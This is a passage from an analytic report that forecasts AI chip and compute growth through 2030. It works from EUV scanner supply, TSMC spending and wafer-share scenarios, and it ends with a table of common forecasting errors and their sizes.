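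Two older works show how forecasters used to approach the problem. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% Likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) gave a 46% chance that chip and power production would grow enough for transformative AI by 2043. ASML had sold roughly 200 low-NA scanners by then, so the paper is mainly of historical interest. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI considered growth in GPU production of 30% to 100% a year and expected packaging and memory to be the tightest limits on chip supply.

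Bank estimates end in 2027 or 2028 but give more detail on who gets the scanners. Lapedus, in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*, quotes Krish Sankar of the investment bank TD Cowen, who estimated that TSMC could get 38 of ASML's 88 EUV scanners in 2027 but wanted about 45. If every customer fell short by the same proportion, total demand would be about 104 scanners. The shortfall of 16 would equal less than 4% of the fleet at the end of 2027. For 2028, JPMorgan and Morningstar both use about 110 low-NA scanners, but both figures come from ASML's own plans, so they are not independent evidence for those plans.

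Sankar also reported that investors expected TSMC's capital spending to rise by about 38%, from $56–60 billion in 2026 to $80 billion in 2027, and then by 25% to $100 billion in 2028. This would be enough to support the planned case, although the spending also pays for buildings, packaging and higher equipment prices.

### Why AI compute has grown faster than wafer capacity

AI compute has grown much faster than 24% a year. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022 (90% confidence interval: 2.7 to 4.1). That period includes a surge in 2023, so 2.5 is the better guide to current growth. Both estimates count chips when companies sell them, not when data centres switch them on.

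The factor of 2.5 combines growth in total wafers, in AI's share of them and in compute per wafer. The earlier figures for output at 3 to 5 nanometres, about 2.5 million wafers in 2024 and 4.25 million in 2026, imply growth of 30% a year. Dean's factor of 1.35 a year can be used for compute per wafer because it already adjusts for larger chips. He expected chip efficiency to improve 2.5-fold in the three years from the H100 to Rubin, and attributed a factor of 1.7 to TSMC's move from its 4-nanometre to its 3-nanometre process, which leaves a factor of about 1.5 for design. The rest of the overall factor of 2.5 has to come from AI's growing share of wafers.

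| Source of growth | Factor per year | Part of total growth |
|---|---|---|
| More leading-edge wafers | 1.30 | 29% |
| Larger AI share of those wafers | 1.42 | 38% |
| Finer manufacturing process | 1.19 | 19% |
| Better chip design | 1.14 | 14% |
| Total | 2.5 | 100% |

The last column uses logarithms because the factors multiply. The split between process and design is the least certain part, because designers decide how to use the extra transistors that a finer process gives them. Memory cells on a logic chip barely shrank between these two nodes, so 1.7 probably overstates the contribution of the process.

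Growth in the largest computing clusters is consistent with this split. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the performance of leading systems grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, as the number of chips and the performance per chip each grew by a factor of 1.6. Part of the gain per chip came from larger chips. Dividing the total by Dean's 1.35 implies that the area of AI silicon in these systems grew by a factor of about 1.9 a year, close to the 1.85 in the table (1.30 × 1.42).

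If AI's share of wafers stopped rising and wafer capacity grew as in the planned case, AI compute would grow by a factor of about 1.7 a year (1.24 × 1.35), and its doubling time would lengthen from nine months to about 16. The low and high cases give factors of 1.6 and 1.8.

If AI compute kept growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, it would be 39 times as large in 2030 as in 2026. Better chips would account for a factor of 3.3, so the number of AI wafers would have to grow almost twelvefold.

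| Case | Growth in wafer capacity, 2026 to 2030 | AI's share in 2030 if it was 26% in 2026 | If it was 19% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | × 1.9 | 164% | 120% |
| Planned | × 2.4 | 128% | 94% |
| High | × 3.0 | 103% | 76% |

The starting share is 26% if the fleet averaged 75 wafers an hour in 2026, and 19% if it averaged 100. At 26%, growth by a factor of 2.5 a year cannot last until 2030 even in the high case. At 19% it could, but AI would have to take almost the whole fleet in the planned case. Growth is therefore likely to slow by about 2030 unless chip designs start improving much faster than they have so far.

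Growth could slow before the scanner fleet is fully used. Epoch AI has argued that investors will expand in steps because returns are uncertain, and that larger projects take longer to complete. Either would reduce demand for chips. Packaging and memory were still tighter limits than scanners in 2025, so the drop from 3.3 to 2.5 is not evidence of a scanner shortage.

### Common errors and their size

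Estimates of the ceiling differ by more than a factor of ten, mostly because forecasters use different definitions. The table lists the most common mistakes and their sizes. The sizes are based on the figures above and earlier examples, so they will vary with the year and the case.

| Mistake | Example | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Treating growth in shipments as growth in the fleet | 30% instead of 23% in 2027 | 7 percentage points a year |
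| Counting scanners delivered during the year as if they had run all year | 450 instead of 408 in 2027 | 10% too high |
| Using an outdated shipment plan | 700 scanners in 2030 instead of 810 | 14% too low |
| Using specified throughput for new scanners | 230 wafers an hour instead of about 117 | Twice too high |
| Including faster scanners but not extra exposures | 328 GW instead of 252 GW in 2030 | 30% too high |
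| Assuming that AI uses every scanner | 100% instead of a quarter to a half | Two to four times too high |
| Reading a world total as yearly output | 370 GW instead of 74 GW in 2031 | Five times too high |
| Reading chip power as data centre power | 0.7 kW instead of 1.3 kW for an H100 | Almost half too low |
| Treating capacity as output | 100% use instead of 80% | 25% too high |
| Treating growth in chip revenue as growth in wafers | 22% instead of 5.4% in 2025 | Four times too high |

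Chip power and data centre power are easy to confuse because both are measured in gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that all the AI chips it tracks would draw over 10 gigawatts, not counting servers and data centres. Europe 2031 puts AI data centre capacity at about 30 gigawatts around the same time. Cooling, networking and other server parts explain much of the difference, but probably not all of it.

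Deloitte's revenue figures cover the whole chip industry. AI chips sell for so much more per wafer than other chips that industry revenue can rise steeply while the number of wafers hardly changes. The 80% in the row above is the long-term average utilization of fabs, according to SemiAnalysis. Leading-edge fabs exceed that average during a shortage, so this error matters more for forecasts that include a slump.

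The growth of a single company's compute is also a poor guide to growth in the world total. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic are adding compute faster than the overall industry, and suggests that their capacity in H100-equivalents could grow about fourfold in 2026. They can outgrow the total only by taking a larger share of it, so their growth must eventually slow to the industry's rate.

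Ignoring production time causes a smaller error. Advanced wafers took 14 to 20 weeks to process in 2021, according to *Between Spark and Silicon*, and packaging adds more time. If capacity grows by 24% a year, a forecast that ignores a four-month delay is about 7% too high.

These errors multiply when a forecast contains several of them. For example, dividing the planned case's 810 scanners by 1.1 scanners per gigawatt, the ratio at the NXE:3800E's specified speed, gives about 740 gigawatts a year in 2030. That is more than six times the 113 gigawatts in the updated version of Patel's estimate, which starts from the same number of scanners.
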